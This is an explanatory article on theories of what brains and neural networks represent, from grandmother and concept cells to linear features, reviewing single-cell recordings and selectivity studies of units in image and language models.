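# Theories of what neural networks represent, from grandmother cells to linear features, and how they have fared

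## What the theories claim and how they can be tested

A theory of neural representation describes how a brain or an artificial neural network holds information about things such as a face, an edge in a picture or the gender of a noun. Neuroscientists have proposed such theories for brain cells since the 1960s, and computer scientists for artificial networks since the 1980s. Four have had a wide following: that single cells stand for single concepts, that successive layers build objects out of edges, that relations between words are constant steps in a space of numbers, and that networks store concepts as directions in such a space.

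### Units, layers and activation space

An artificial neural network consists of small computing elements, called units, arranged in successive layers. In the standard design, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe in a review in *Nature*, each unit takes the outputs of the layer below, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the network's final output, and no engineer decides what any unit should respond to.

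Suppose a layer of three units receives the two numbers 3 and 1. The first unit has weights 1 and −1, the second −1 and 1, and the third 0 and 1. Their weighted sums are 2, −2 and 1, and after the ReLU their activations are 2, 0 and 1. The list (2, 0, 1) is an activation vector. It is a point in the layer's activation space, which has three dimensions, one for each unit. The same arithmetic applies to real layers, which often have thousands of units and therefore activation spaces with thousands of dimensions.

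A direction is a line through activation space, and it may mix several units. The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) mixes the first and third. The projection measures how far the activation vector reaches along a direction, and it is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For the activation vector (2, 0, 1), the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Each unit's own axis is also a direction, and the projection onto it is that unit's activation. This is why Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a single interpretable unit as a special case of a direction.

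Convolutional networks are the classic design for images. A filter, which also counts as a unit here, applies one small set of weights at every position, so it detects the same pattern anywhere in the image. Pooling layers then keep only the largest value in each small patch, which makes the result less sensitive to small shifts.

Networks that process language begin by turning each word into a word vector, a list of numbers that the network learns during training. LeCun and colleagues note that the vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday end up very similar when the training task is to predict the next word in news stories. Today's language models are mostly transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a transformer keeps a running activation vector, the residual stream, for every word or word fragment in the text. Attention modules carry information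 between positions, and blocks of ordinary units, known as MLP blocks, transform the vector at each position. Both add their results to the stream.

A network's design affects which theories make sense for a given part of it. Inside an MLP block, the ReLU or a similar function acts on each unit separately, so the unit axes have a special status. No operation singles out the axes of the residual stream, so one could rotate the whole space and preserve the computation. The claim that one unit stands for one concept therefore has a clear meaning inside the block but very little meaning in the stream.

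### Local and distributed codes

In a local code, one unit stands for one thing, whereas in a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many units stands for one thing, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) set out this contrast for artificial networks. In a separate paper that year, Hinton showed that a network can learn distributed codes from examples.

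One argument for distributed codes is that they generalise without extra machinery. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. With a local code, this changes only the connections of the chimpanzee unit, so the network infers nothing about gorillas unless its designer adds another process. With a distributed code, the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas share units, so the same change also raises the network's estimate that gorillas like onions. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections undo the change in the units common to all apes, while the units that distinguish chimpanzees keep their association with liking onions.

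Distributed codes can also reduce the number of units needed. Hinton and colleagues imagine *n* units, each of which responds to any point within a radius *r* of its own centre in a space of *k* dimensions (the position and orientation of an edge, for instance). The number of places along a line that the units can distinguish grows in proportion to *n* · *r*ᵏ⁻¹. With six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, even though each unit is less specific. If each unit instead covers its own small zone, accuracy grows only with the *k*th root of *n*. Distributed codes have this advantage only when few features are present at once, because many features together produce a pattern that fits many combinations. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them slightly overlapping directions, is a later, related idea.

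The two codes are hard to tell apart in practice. If activity spreads from a local unit to the units for related things, many units are active under either scheme. According to Hinton and colleagues, the main remaining difference is that the local code has a single unit that serves as a "handle" for the concept. Finding one very selective unit in a recording does not establish which code the network uses.

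### The four theories

The oldest theory proposes a local code in the brain. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) defines a grandmother cell as a neuron that responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus, such as the sight of one's grandmother. The name comes from a story in a lecture course of the late 1960s. A brain might contain many cells with the same response to the same grandmother, so losing one or two need not abolish the percept. A stricter definition by Bowers, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013), adds that the cell must not directly contribute to the representation of anything else. A cell that fires strongly for one face and weakly for a dozen others might meet a looser definition but not this one.

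The edge-to-object theory concerns networks that recognise images. In LeCun and colleagues' version, the first layer detects edges at particular places and angles, the second detects small arrangements of edges called motifs, the third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. They qualify their account with "typically" and "may", which some stronger versions leave out.

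Mikolov, Yih and Zweig introduced word-vector arithmetic in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). They reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". Their method assumes that all pairs of words sharing a relation differ by the same offset. To answer "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", it computes *b* − *a* + *c* and picks the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result.

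The most recent theory, the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks represent features as directions in activation space. On this view, the projection of the activations onto a direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding the direction to the activations changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Elhage and colleagues popularised the term in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that had used it by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

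These theories overlap. A constant offset between word vectors is a direction, so word arithmetic is an early case of linear features. A grandmother cell is also a direction, the axis of a single unit that represents nothing else. The edge-to-object theory is mainly about the order in which features appear, and it is compatible with features being encoded by single units or across many units.

### Existence claims and universal claims

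Each theory can be stated as a weaker existence claim, that networks or brains store some features in the way it describes, or as a stronger universal claim, that they store all features that way.

| Theory | Existence claim | Universal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother cells | Some cells or units respond to one specific thing and to nothing else | Every familiar thing has its own cell or unit |
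| Edge-to-object layers | Some layers contain units that detect edges, parts or objects | Image networks recognise objects by assembling edges into motifs, motifs into parts and parts into objects |
| Word-vector arithmetic | Some relations between words correspond to a nearly constant offset | All pairs of words that share a relation differ by the same offset |
| Linear features | Some features correspond to directions | All features correspond to directions |

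Researchers call the claim that some features are linear the weak form of the hypothesis, and the claim that all features are linear the strong form. Definitions of the strong form vary slightly. Lee and colleagues apply it to all features that a network uses, whereas *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) applies it to "all or the vast majority", so a single counterexample cannot refute that version.

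One sound example is enough to establish an existence claim, but such a claim is much harder to refute than a claim about all features, which fails if there is one sound counterexample. Lee and colleagues object that no non-linear feature can count against the weak form, which says only that some features are linear, because a defender can always reply that this feature was never one of them. They propose that anyone who makes a linear claim should name the model, the place inside it, the feature and the data.

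In its plain sense, "feature" means a property of the input that a network is said to represent. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) formally defines features as directions in activation space, which makes the strong form of the linear hypothesis true by definition. Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the concept shows in the model's behaviour. Only a definition that leaves the shape open, as theirs does, allows an experiment to find a feature that is not a direction.

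### The main tests

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide methods for studying networks into those that only observe and those that intervene. Recording is the simplest kind of observation. Researchers present many inputs, note how strongly a cell or unit responds to each, and compute its selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to one class of input than to others. No experimenter can present every possible input, so a recording can't show that a cell or unit responds to one thing and to nothing else. A polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated things, can look perfectly selective if the test inputs include only one of them.

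A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject, from activation vectors. Lee and colleagues define a feature as linearly represented at a given place if there are weights *W* and a constant *b* for which the prediction *W*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation vector, has an average error on the chosen data within a tolerance fixed in advance. Keeping the probe linear limits how much of the task it can learn to do by itself.

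Ablation means switching off a unit or direction and checking what the network can no longer do. Ablating the first unit in the small example turns (2, 0, 1) into (0, 0, 1). Ablating the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) means subtracting the projection along it, which leaves (0.8, 0, −0.6). A ReLU layer never produces a negative activation, so the layer could not reach this state by itself, and some of the damage that follows may come from the unusual state rather than from the loss of the direction.

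Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction. Adding five times (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the original vector gives (5, 0, 5) and raises the projection from 2 to 7. If the direction represents French, for example, the model's output should shift towards French and otherwise stay much the same.

A control comparison repeats a test where the supposed structure is missing. Researchers may shuffle the labels, use an untrained network or steer with a random direction of equal length. A probe that scores 90 per cent is poor evidence if it also scores 88 per cent on shuffled labels. Lee and colleagues describe a design by Guo and co-workers that compares the linear fit between attributes, such as age or occupation, and their vectors with the fit after randomly re-pairing them.

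### From finding a property to explaining a mechanism

Lee and colleagues find that work on linear features often confuses the claim that a feature can be read from a model's activations with the claim that the model uses it to produce its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the history of neuroscience and work on artificial networks to distinguish four successive claims: that a property is present in a network, that the network uses it, that the part carrying it has a known role in the computation, and that this role has a known place in the organisation of the whole. Each claim needs its own evidence.

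Recordings and probes, with controls, can show that information is present in a system, but not whether the system uses it. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode a picture's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only a subset of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Language models can likewise encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require. To show that a system uses the information, an experimenter has to remove or change it and see whether later processing or behaviour changes as expected.

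Such an effect still does not show what the part does. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, singing breaks down at once, but a bird with permanent damage to that region recovers its song. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits downstream, so its effect overstates the region's own contribution. Ablating an attention head in an artificial network can instead understate the head's contribution, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss. Researchers get evidence for a part's role by stating its supposed operation beforehand and predicting which internal quantities should change, when they should change, and which should stay the same.

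Organisation concerns how the roles depend on one another. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in both halves of a frontal motor area show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern recovered quickly. When they silenced both halves, the pattern did not recover before the waiting period ended. They concluded that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which recording from one side could not have shown. In artificial networks, the counterpart is a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation.

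Hu and colleagues add that the choice of what to study is a hypothesis. Researchers will tend to explain behaviour in terms of whatever they look for, such as selective units or directions, even if the computation is organised at some other level. Measurement choices also affect every step, since the outcome of an intervention can depend on how the experimenter corrupts the input and scores the result.

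### Four possible verdicts

A claim has *held* if it survived, in its original wording, tests that could have refuted it. It has *held in a narrower form* if the evidence supports it only for certain features, layers, models or kinds of data, or only after its defenders weakened the wording. It has been *replaced* if researchers abandoned it for an account that fits the same observations better. It is *open* if good tests conflict or nobody has yet run a decisive test. A theory's existence claim and universal claim can receive different verdicts, as can the claim that a feature is present and the claim that the network uses it.

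## Recordings from single brain cells

### From edges to grandmothers

The idea that a single cell might stand for a person grew out of experiments on cats. In papers published in 1962 and 1965, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described recordings from single cells in the visual cortex. A "simple" cell responds to a bar or edge at one angle in one place, whereas a "complex" cell responds to the same angle over a range of places. They proposed that several simple cells that respond to the same angle at neighbouring places converge on one complex cell, and that any of them can make it fire. By similar logic, a cell that needs several different inputs at once would respond only to a combination of edges, such as a corner. Hubel and Wiesel ended the 1965 paper by calling it "anyone's guess" how far such analysis could go.

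In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that convergence continues until single cells, which he called "gnostic" neurons, respond to faces, hands, places and other complex things. According to *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, he also drew on studies of brain damage. Monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, an area low on the side of the brain, became worse at telling objects apart by sight, and some human patients lost the ability to recognise one kind of thing, such as faces. Konorski therefore grouped gnostic neurons into "fields" and predicted that destroying a field would abolish recognition of its whole category. Brain imaging has since found specialised regions much like his fields, but a region for faces could exist even if no cell in it stood for one particular face.

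The name "grandmother cell" came from the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin, who did not know of Konorski's proposal. In a story he told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a surgeon finds some 18,000 cells, rather than a single one, that respond only to a mother. He removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy still understands what a mother is and remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but he cannot say who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. *Genealogy* dates the story to 1967 in its abstract and to about 1969 in its main text. The later date fits better because Roth's novel came out in 1969.

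In 1969 and 1972 Charles Gross, who later wrote *Genealogy*, and his colleagues at MIT reported the first real candidates for grandmother cells, which were cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively to hands or faces. Konorski took them as confirmation of his theory. However, even the most selective face cells usually fire weakly to various other faces, and Gross thought that a specialised group of cells with overlapping responses might represent each face. He found little good evidence of cells for other things that matter to monkeys, such as fruit or branches, although training can produce cells very specific to arbitrary objects.

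Horace Barlow took a middle position in a 1972 paper that proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He thought that one cell could not represent all the dimensions of a percept, but that a small number of cells could. William James had imagined a single "pontifical" cell as the seat of consciousness in 1890, and Barlow called his cells "cardinal" because there are more cardinals than popes.

### The Jennifer Aniston cell

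The best-known recordings come from eight people with severe epilepsy, whom Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find the source of the patients' seizures, which let the researchers record from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

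In a first session, patients saw an average of 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers noted which pictures made any cell respond. In later sessions, they showed three to eight different views of each of those people or things, with an average of 89 pictures per session. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

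Over 21 sessions the electrodes picked up 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small clusters of neurons that the analysis could not separate. If each signal is counted as one cell, 132 cells responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures. To test whether a cell responded to a person rather than to a particular photograph, the researchers measured how well its firing separated all the pictures of that person from all the others. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Fifty-one cells scored higher on this test than they did with 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures, and their median score was 0.94. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people or things.

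The most famous cell was in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures, including seven of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It fired about five times shortly after each of the seven appeared, was otherwise almost silent, and scored 1. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. In another patient, a cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her dressed as Catwoman, to a drawing of her and to her written name. A cluster in a third recording responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. These responses therefore depend on who or what the patient recognises, and not simply on shapes and colours. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a 2014 review, reports that researchers could work out from such cells which person a patient was seeing,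 but generally not which picture of that person.

### How many favourites does a cell have?

Quian Quiroga and colleagues doubted that each cell coded for only one thing. Some cells responded to more than one person, and the patients saw only a tiny fraction of the things they could recognise during the tests. The researchers had also found effective pictures so quickly that each cell probably responded to other things too. *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* (Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch, Scientific American, 2013) reports that the researchers tested the Aniston cell with more pictures related to her the day after finding it, and that it also fired in response to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

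Finding responsive cells so quickly suggests that each cell has many favourites. If a patient can recognise 10,000 things and each cell has exactly one favourite, a set of 100 pictures of different things has a 1 per cent chance of including a given cell's favourite. With about 42 cells per session, the researchers should then find an average of 0.42 responsive cells per session. They actually found 7.9. Choosing pictures that patients knew well could explain the gap only if it made a match about nineteen times as likely.

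That average comes from Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, which is also the original source of the often-repeated estimate that each cell responds to 50 to 150 things. They define sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of all the things a person can recognise that make a cell respond. For a grandmother cell, *a* = 1/*U*, where *U* is the number of those things. Suppose a cell responds to *s* pictures out of *S*, and that every value of *a* was equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives the probability density

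p(*a*) = (*S* + 1) · C(*S*, *s*) · *a*^*s* · (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*),

where C(*S*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* pictures from *S*. For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, the density peaks at 1 per cent, which would mean 100 favourites among 10,000 things. But a true grandmother cell whose favourite happened to be in the set would give exactly the same curve. A single cell's record therefore cannot settle the matter, and the researchers had to consider all the cells and pictures in a session together.

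They did this for 1,425 signals from 34 sessions with 11 patients, and concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 per cent, with a best estimate of 0.54 per cent. At that estimate, if an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. If the medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, a typical picture would activate about five million.

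The estimate is rough because it assumes that all cells are equally sparse, which fits the data only partly. At 0.54 per cent, a cell has a 1 − 0.9946⁸⁸ = 38 per cent chance of responding to at least one of 88 pictures, so about 16 of the 42 cells should have responded, twice the number that did. Some cells may respond to hardly anything, while others respond to more things than average. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive cells, their estimate rose to 0.9 per cent, or 90 to 270 things per cell.

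Other biases work in the opposite direction. Electrodes miss silent cells, and familiar pictures may excite more cells than unfamiliar ones. The Scientific American article puts the number of cells per concept at no more than about a million, and perhaps 10 or 100 times fewer. The number of favourites per cell would fall in proportion, to an average of one or less for a person who knows 10,000 things. But that average would include the silent cells, and it would not explain the second favourites that the researchers saw. Waydo and colleagues also consider that the cells might signal how recent or familiar a thing is. A cell might then respond to one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking, which would make it something like a temporary grandmother cell.

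Recent recordings suggest that how sparse the code appears depends on whether researchers test for individual items or broad categories. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025) reports sparse coding of individual remembered items, but only in the hippocampus and only for items whose first presentation had raised a cell's firing. In *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025), a study of 721 neurons in 24 people, many neurons contributed to the code for each of five broad categories of picture. The two results are compatible because a category contains many items, and neither study establishes that any cell represents only one thing.

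Under a simple version of convergence, codes should also become steadily sparser from one visual area to the next. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) cites measurements showing no increase in sparseness between V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V4, an intermediate one. But V4 comes well before the medial temporal lobe, so sparseness could still increase later.

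### The dispute over what a cell stands for

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that neuroscientists had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. On his account, a cell can respond to several things and still code for only one. It fires most strongly to its own category and more weakly to similar ones, and the brain identifies the category when the firing passes a threshold.

In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland (2010) object that Bowers never defined "codes for". They suggest that he means the place where a system stores its knowledge, and give the example of a reading model with one unit for each word. The input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue", so activity spreads over several units. But the model's knowledge that "time" is a word lies only in the connections of the unit for "time", and removing that unit makes the model stop treating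 "time" as a word. If Bowers means this, recordings cannot settle what a cell codes for, because they measure activity and not the knowledge stored in connections.

Bowers also suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli in the estimate might all be of the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that if a sparseness of at least 0.2 per cent corresponded to a single thing, someone could know at most 1/0.002 = 500 things, which is far too few.

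Their main objection is that nobody can say which things should have their own cell. People meet most objects, such as a particular slice of toast, only once, and recognise them from experience with similar ones. A single cell for toast in general could not represent differences between kinds of toast, which sometimes matter. If every remembered slice had its own cell, recognising a new slice would draw on many cells, so the code would no longer be local.

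In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers replies that the theory covers only familiar categories. On this view, McClelland needs a cell for a particular tulip only if he can tell it apart from other tulips. Bowers makes the same point against a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao. They found that face cells in monkeys each respond along one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", and that about 200 such cells can specify a face. They concluded that single cells do not encode individual faces, but they had used faces of humans the monkeys did not know, and no theory predicts dedicated cells for those. Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same criticism in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* (2019). It is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it also narrows the theory, which now needs another code for everything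 unfamiliar.

Much of the disagreement depends on how "grandmother cell" is defined. Nobody in this dispute believes that exactly one cell stands for each concept. Bowers allows several cells per concept, and the Scientific American article points out that the chance of finding the only Aniston cell among billions would be minuscule. The article calls another version, in which many cells stand for each concept but each cell stands for only one, plausible but very difficult or impossible to prove. A defender can also redefine the concept after seeing the results, by saying that a cell that fires to both Aniston and Kudrow stands for the two blonde women in *Friends*. That claim can be tested only if the defender names the concept before showing the next picture. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch prefer the term "concept cells", and allow that one cell may respond to several concepts, usually related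 ones.

### Did the idea fail because it was vague?

Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that nobody refuted the grandmother cell. The idea began as a metaphor and never acquired a fixed meaning. Researchers did not agree on whether the cell should respond only to sight or also to voices and smells, or whether it should respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother. The idea also lacked a mechanism. Barwich thinks sparse coding, in which a small group of cells responds to each thing, is a better account, because learned associations can explain why one cell responds to two actresses from the same series.

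Researchers define grandmother cells differently, which supports the charge of vagueness. Gross treats gnostic neurons and grandmother cells as virtually identical, whereas Barwich insists that they differ. *An extension of the localist representation theory* counts cells for whole categories, such as animals, as grandmother cells. Max Coltheart, commenting on Bowers's post, excludes such cells by definition because one's grandmother is a single person, not a category.

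But at least one version, the definition *a* = 1/*U*, makes a numerical prediction, and the recordings from the medial temporal lobe count against it as a general account of cells there. Bowers's strict definition, under which a cell helps to represent only one thing, is also clear, but recordings alone cannot test it. Barwich is therefore right about how the field used the term, but the claim that nobody refuted the idea is too broad.

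Roy (2020), in a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, defends grandmother cells by arguing that they are the same as concept cells, which researchers have found. Roy adds that a cell whose activity has its own meaning cannot belong to a population code. This does not follow, because each cell in a small group can be informative while the group identifies a person more reliably than any one of them. Roy also cites an estimate that 40 per cent of cells in the medial temporal lobe are abstract. The comparable figure in the 2005 data is 39 per cent of the 132 responsive cells, but only about 5 per cent of all 993 cells.

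### Does the brain need such cells?

Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that very selective cells may exist but doubt that recognition depends on them. They describe recordings from 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that were sorting pictures into trees and non-trees. A computer model trained on the recordings identified the category 83 per cent of the time. Leaving out the 57 cells that responded to only one category made no significant difference, but leaving out 49 cells with broader tuning made the model much worse. However, none of the selective cells responded to every picture in its category, so they were poor candidates for "tree cells". Leaving cells out of the analysis also does not show what would happen if the monkey lost them.

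Thomas and French add that they know of no patient who has lost the ability to recognise just one familiar person or object. A review of 79 patients with category-specific deficits included no such case. The lack of such cases is only weak evidence against grandmother cells, because no ordinary injury would destroy only the cells for one person if they were scattered among cells for other people.

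The evidence is clearer for concept cells. Surgeons removed the hippocampus and adjoining regions from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. He could still recognise people and objects but could no longer form lasting new memories. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch conclude in the Scientific American article that their own patient did not need the Aniston cell to recognise Aniston. They think such cells help to form new memories about her.

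## What single units in artificial networks respond to

Researchers can record how every unit in an artificial network responds to more than a million images, which they cannot do with the neurons in a patient's brain. This leaves much less guesswork about what else might excite a unit, but researchers still have to decide how selective a unit must be to count as a detector.

### Cats, lamps, sentiment and Spider-Man

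Grandmother cells inspired the work behind Google's "cat neuron" of 2012. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled pictures. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections to reproduce frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They showed it 37,000 other pictures, about a third of them faces, and looked for the unit and activation threshold that best separated the faces from the rest. The best unit classified 81.7 per cent of the pictures correctly. In a similar test, the best unit for cat faces reached about 75 per cent.

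Most of the pictures in each test showed something else, so always answering "no" would have scored 64.8 per cent. The best unit for cats in the same network before training scored 66 per cent, so picking the best of many units explains little of the result. The content of the videos also mattered: when the researchers removed training images with detectable faces, the best face unit fell to 72.5 per cent, slightly below a simple linear filter's 74 per cent. The cat neuron still misjudged one picture in four, so it was far from a cell that responds only to cats.

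In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a convolutional network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most, isolated the regions responsible, and asked paid workers to name a common theme and mark the images that did not fit. The share of images that fitted is the unit's precision. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 per cent. In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for different types of lamp, although the network was trained without object labels.

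The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with the number of scene categories for which that object was the best clue (0.84) than with how often the object appeared (0.54). However, the other 115 units detected no object, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that textures or parts of objects also helped the network to recognise scenes.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported a well-known unit in a language model in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network, which updates its activations as it reads text step by step, to predict the next character of 82 million Amazon product reviews. When they used its 4,096 units to classify reviews as positive or negative, they noticed that the classifier relied almost entirely on one unit. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30 per cent of a set of film reviews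 correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all the units. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value also made the network write positive or negative reviews, although some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences.

The closest parallels to the Jennifer Aniston cell come from CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match images with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and pictures of the written word "spider". Another responds to Donald Trump. Of about 650 images that the researchers labelled by hand, over 90 per cent of those that activated this unit most strongly (more than 30 standard deviations above zero) were related to Trump. The unit also responded, though less strongly, to people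 who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. A third unit responds to the series *Friends*, and to Aniston as part of it.

These units respond to a topic rather than to one person, so Goh and colleagues avoid calling them grandmother neurons. They also found that CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of units, not a dedicated unit for each person. According to *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's own account of the work, CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco unit. They suspected that the information lay in a direction or some more complicated structure.

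### How many filters does a category need?

All these discoveries began with a striking unit. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, began with the categories instead and asked how many filters each one needs. They argued that even if the ten images that excite a filter most all show cats, this does not reveal how the filter responds to other cats. A true grandmother filter for cats needs both high precision (most images that activate it above a threshold show cats) and high recall (most images of cats activate it above that threshold).

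They tested the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, on 20 categories of object. Only a few categories, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had filters that came close to this standard.

For each category, Agrawal and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on all 256 filters, ranked the filters by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top one, two, three, five and so on. The table gives how many filters were needed to reach half and nine-tenths of the performance with all 256, in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

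| Category | Filters for 50 per cent | Filters for 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

One filter can detect people fairly well, but detecting sofas takes a large share of the layer's filters. These figures are upper limits on how many filters a new classifier needs, because a different selection might have done as well with fewer. AlexNet itself may combine the filters differently.

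Agrawal and colleagues concluded that most of the code is distributed. As further evidence, they listed the 50 most useful filters for each category and found little overlap between the lists. This evidence is weaker, since a distributed code in Hinton's sense reuses the same units for many things. Some reuse was also unavoidable, because twenty lists of 50 make 1,000 entries and there were only 256 filters, so the average filter had to appear in about four lists.

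### The monarch butterfly unit

Jeffrey Bowers, who defends grandmother cells in the brain, helped make the strongest case against them in image classifiers. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin, Bowers and colleagues (2020) ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet. They recorded how 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers responded to the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly, then scored each unit with several measures of selectivity.

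The results for unit fc6.1199, in the first layer after the convolutional layers, show how much the measures disagree. The unit appears to detect monarch butterflies, and the set contains 1,241 pictures of them.

| Measure | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | What share of the unit's 60 most exciting images are monarchs? | 0.98 |
| Recall at the same threshold | What share of all monarchs are among those 60 images? | 0.05 |
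| Mean-activity selectivity | How far does the average response to monarchs exceed the average response to everything else? | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | How well does the best threshold separate monarchs from everything else? | 0.82 |

This unit counts as a butterfly detector by the standard of Zhou and colleagues, because 59 of the 60 images that activate it most are monarchs. But the other 1,182 monarchs activate it less than those 60 images do, and 72 of them do not activate it at all. The standard does not account for the other images because it uses only the top 60.

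Mean-activity selectivity has a different weakness, in that a unit can score high while responding to only a small part of a category. The measure equals (*m* − *o*) / (*m* + *o*), where *m* is the unit's average activation for the category and *o* its average for all other images. If a unit's activation is 20 for a tenth of the category's images and 0 for the rest, *m* is 2. If *o* is 0.1, the score is 1.9 / 2.1 = 0.90. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9 on this measure, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

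Gale and colleagues prefer informedness, which is the share of the category's images above a threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. They report that over 99 per cent of the images above the best threshold for fc6.1199 are false alarms, meaning images that are not monarchs. The share is this high partly because monarchs are rare in the set, at about one image in 580.

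Take a threshold that 90 per cent of monarchs and 8 per cent of other images exceed. Its informedness is 0.90 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.82, the same as the unit's. About 1,117 monarchs would pass, along with 8 per cent of the 720,295 other images, which is about 57,600. Some 98 per cent of the images above the threshold would then not be monarchs, although the unit had correctly rejected 92 per cent of the others. In a set with equal numbers of monarchs and other images, the same threshold would let through only eight others for every 90 monarchs. (The published figures for fc6.1199 in fact allow a share of at most about 98.7 per cent, because the 72 silent monarchs limit how many can pass.)

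The unit therefore separates monarchs from other images fairly well, but it can't reliably identify them on its own. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to an unknown visual feature that is more common in images of monarchs than in other images. If so, a low score for "monarch" does not show that the unit is unselective, since it could be very selective for a wing pattern that has no ImageNet label.

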